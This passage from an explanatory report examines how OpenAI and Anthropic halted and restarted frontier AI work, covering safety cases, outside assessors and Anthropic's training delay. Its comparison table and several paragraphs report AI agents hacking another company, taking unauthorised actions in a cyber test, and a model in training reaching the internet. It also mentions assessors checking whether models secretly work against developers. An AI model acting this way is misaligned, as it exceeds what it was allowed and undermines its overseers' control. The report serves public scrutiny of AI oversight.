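On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI proposed a gate that would apply earlier, during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. The company's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigations.

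Unlike the readiness certificate, a safety case has to include the reasons why the test results support the decision. For 200 refund agents, the retailer might argue that no fault could cost more than finance's $1 million limit. It would have to show that the alarm works at night, staff answer it and the payment system then rejects refunds, all within the two and a half hours the limit allows. If a drill took three hours, the argument would fail, even if the agents had passed every refund test.

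Moving the gate to before training makes sense because models can do harm before release, and both the September incident and the Hugging Face hack began inside a laboratory. But people who want a training run to continue can write a persuasive document in its favour. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

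By 23 October, OpenAI was using attacks by its own agents as part of the safety cases that decide whether training and evaluation can proceed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before its release. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and a board committee "may" oversee them, wording that allows for decisions neither body examines.

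The same post cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that OpenAI held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. That was a gate decision because it kept a model from reaching the public, whereas the summer pauses stopped work already under way.

### Outside assessors and a planned delay

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will assess alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it.

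The terms on redaction are better than those of the summer exercise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give outsiders the same access as employees.

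Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, makes a similar criticism in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. But messages between engineers could show whether anyone objected to a restart, which test results would not.

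On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay is to address safety and security concerns. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable.

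The retailer could use a similar waiting period before letting new agents help build or configure others. A fixed wait is easy to enforce, but it helps only if staff use the time for tests that could change the decision. Anthropic's delay is also partial, because smaller research continues and will make up some of the lost time, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports.

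### Who judged the restarts

The four halts that followed misbehaviour compare as follows:

| | OpenAI's long-running model | OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack | Anthropic's summer pause | OpenAI in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unwanted actions during internal use | Agents hacked another company | Unauthorised actions, including in a cyber test | A model in training reached the internet |
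| Time to halt | Not stated | Days after the first wrong action | Unclear | Same day |
| Scope | Internal use of one model | Research runs with code or internet tools, then some training | External cyber evaluations and riskier training | Tool-using work on the most capable models |
| Decision-maker | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Restart evidence | A small replay of past failures | A security review of each workload | New blocking tool and tighter internet controls | Attacks by its own agents, followed by repairs |
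| Outside check | None described | METR and Redwood studied the hack and the earlier monitoring | METR engaged to review the incidents | Four assessors signed up after the restart |

OpenAI halted much faster in September than in July, which is consistent with better monitoring. But the two incidents were too different for the comparison to prove that monitoring had improved. In July many agents coordinated a hack, while in September one model gained limited access during training.

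The companies argue that the pauses worked. In its July account, OpenAI describes limited use as a way to find failures that no fixed set of tests can catch, and to fix them before more people get access. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and its monitoring uses computing power it could have used elsewhere. These drawbacks are a reason to take the pauses seriously, although both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public and had an interest in appearing careful.

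Critics reply that the companies set their own conditions, judged whether they had met them and reported the result. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad-hoc decisions to slow down". California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face hack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. He blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The court has not tested those claims yet, but the critics' narrower point about the restarts is well supported. OpenAI explained its July and October restarts only after the models had restarted, and outsiders had not verified its repairs to the monitoring.

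OpenAI wants common standards so that developers that take longer over security don't lose out to faster rivals. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argues that only a law can ensure that every company complies. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed.

The retailer can follow the AI Security Institute's example without waiting for a law. On the day it halts its agents, it can write down its restart conditions so that others can later check whether it met them. Anthropic's restart is due in January, and Amodei has said he will extend the delay if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on security.
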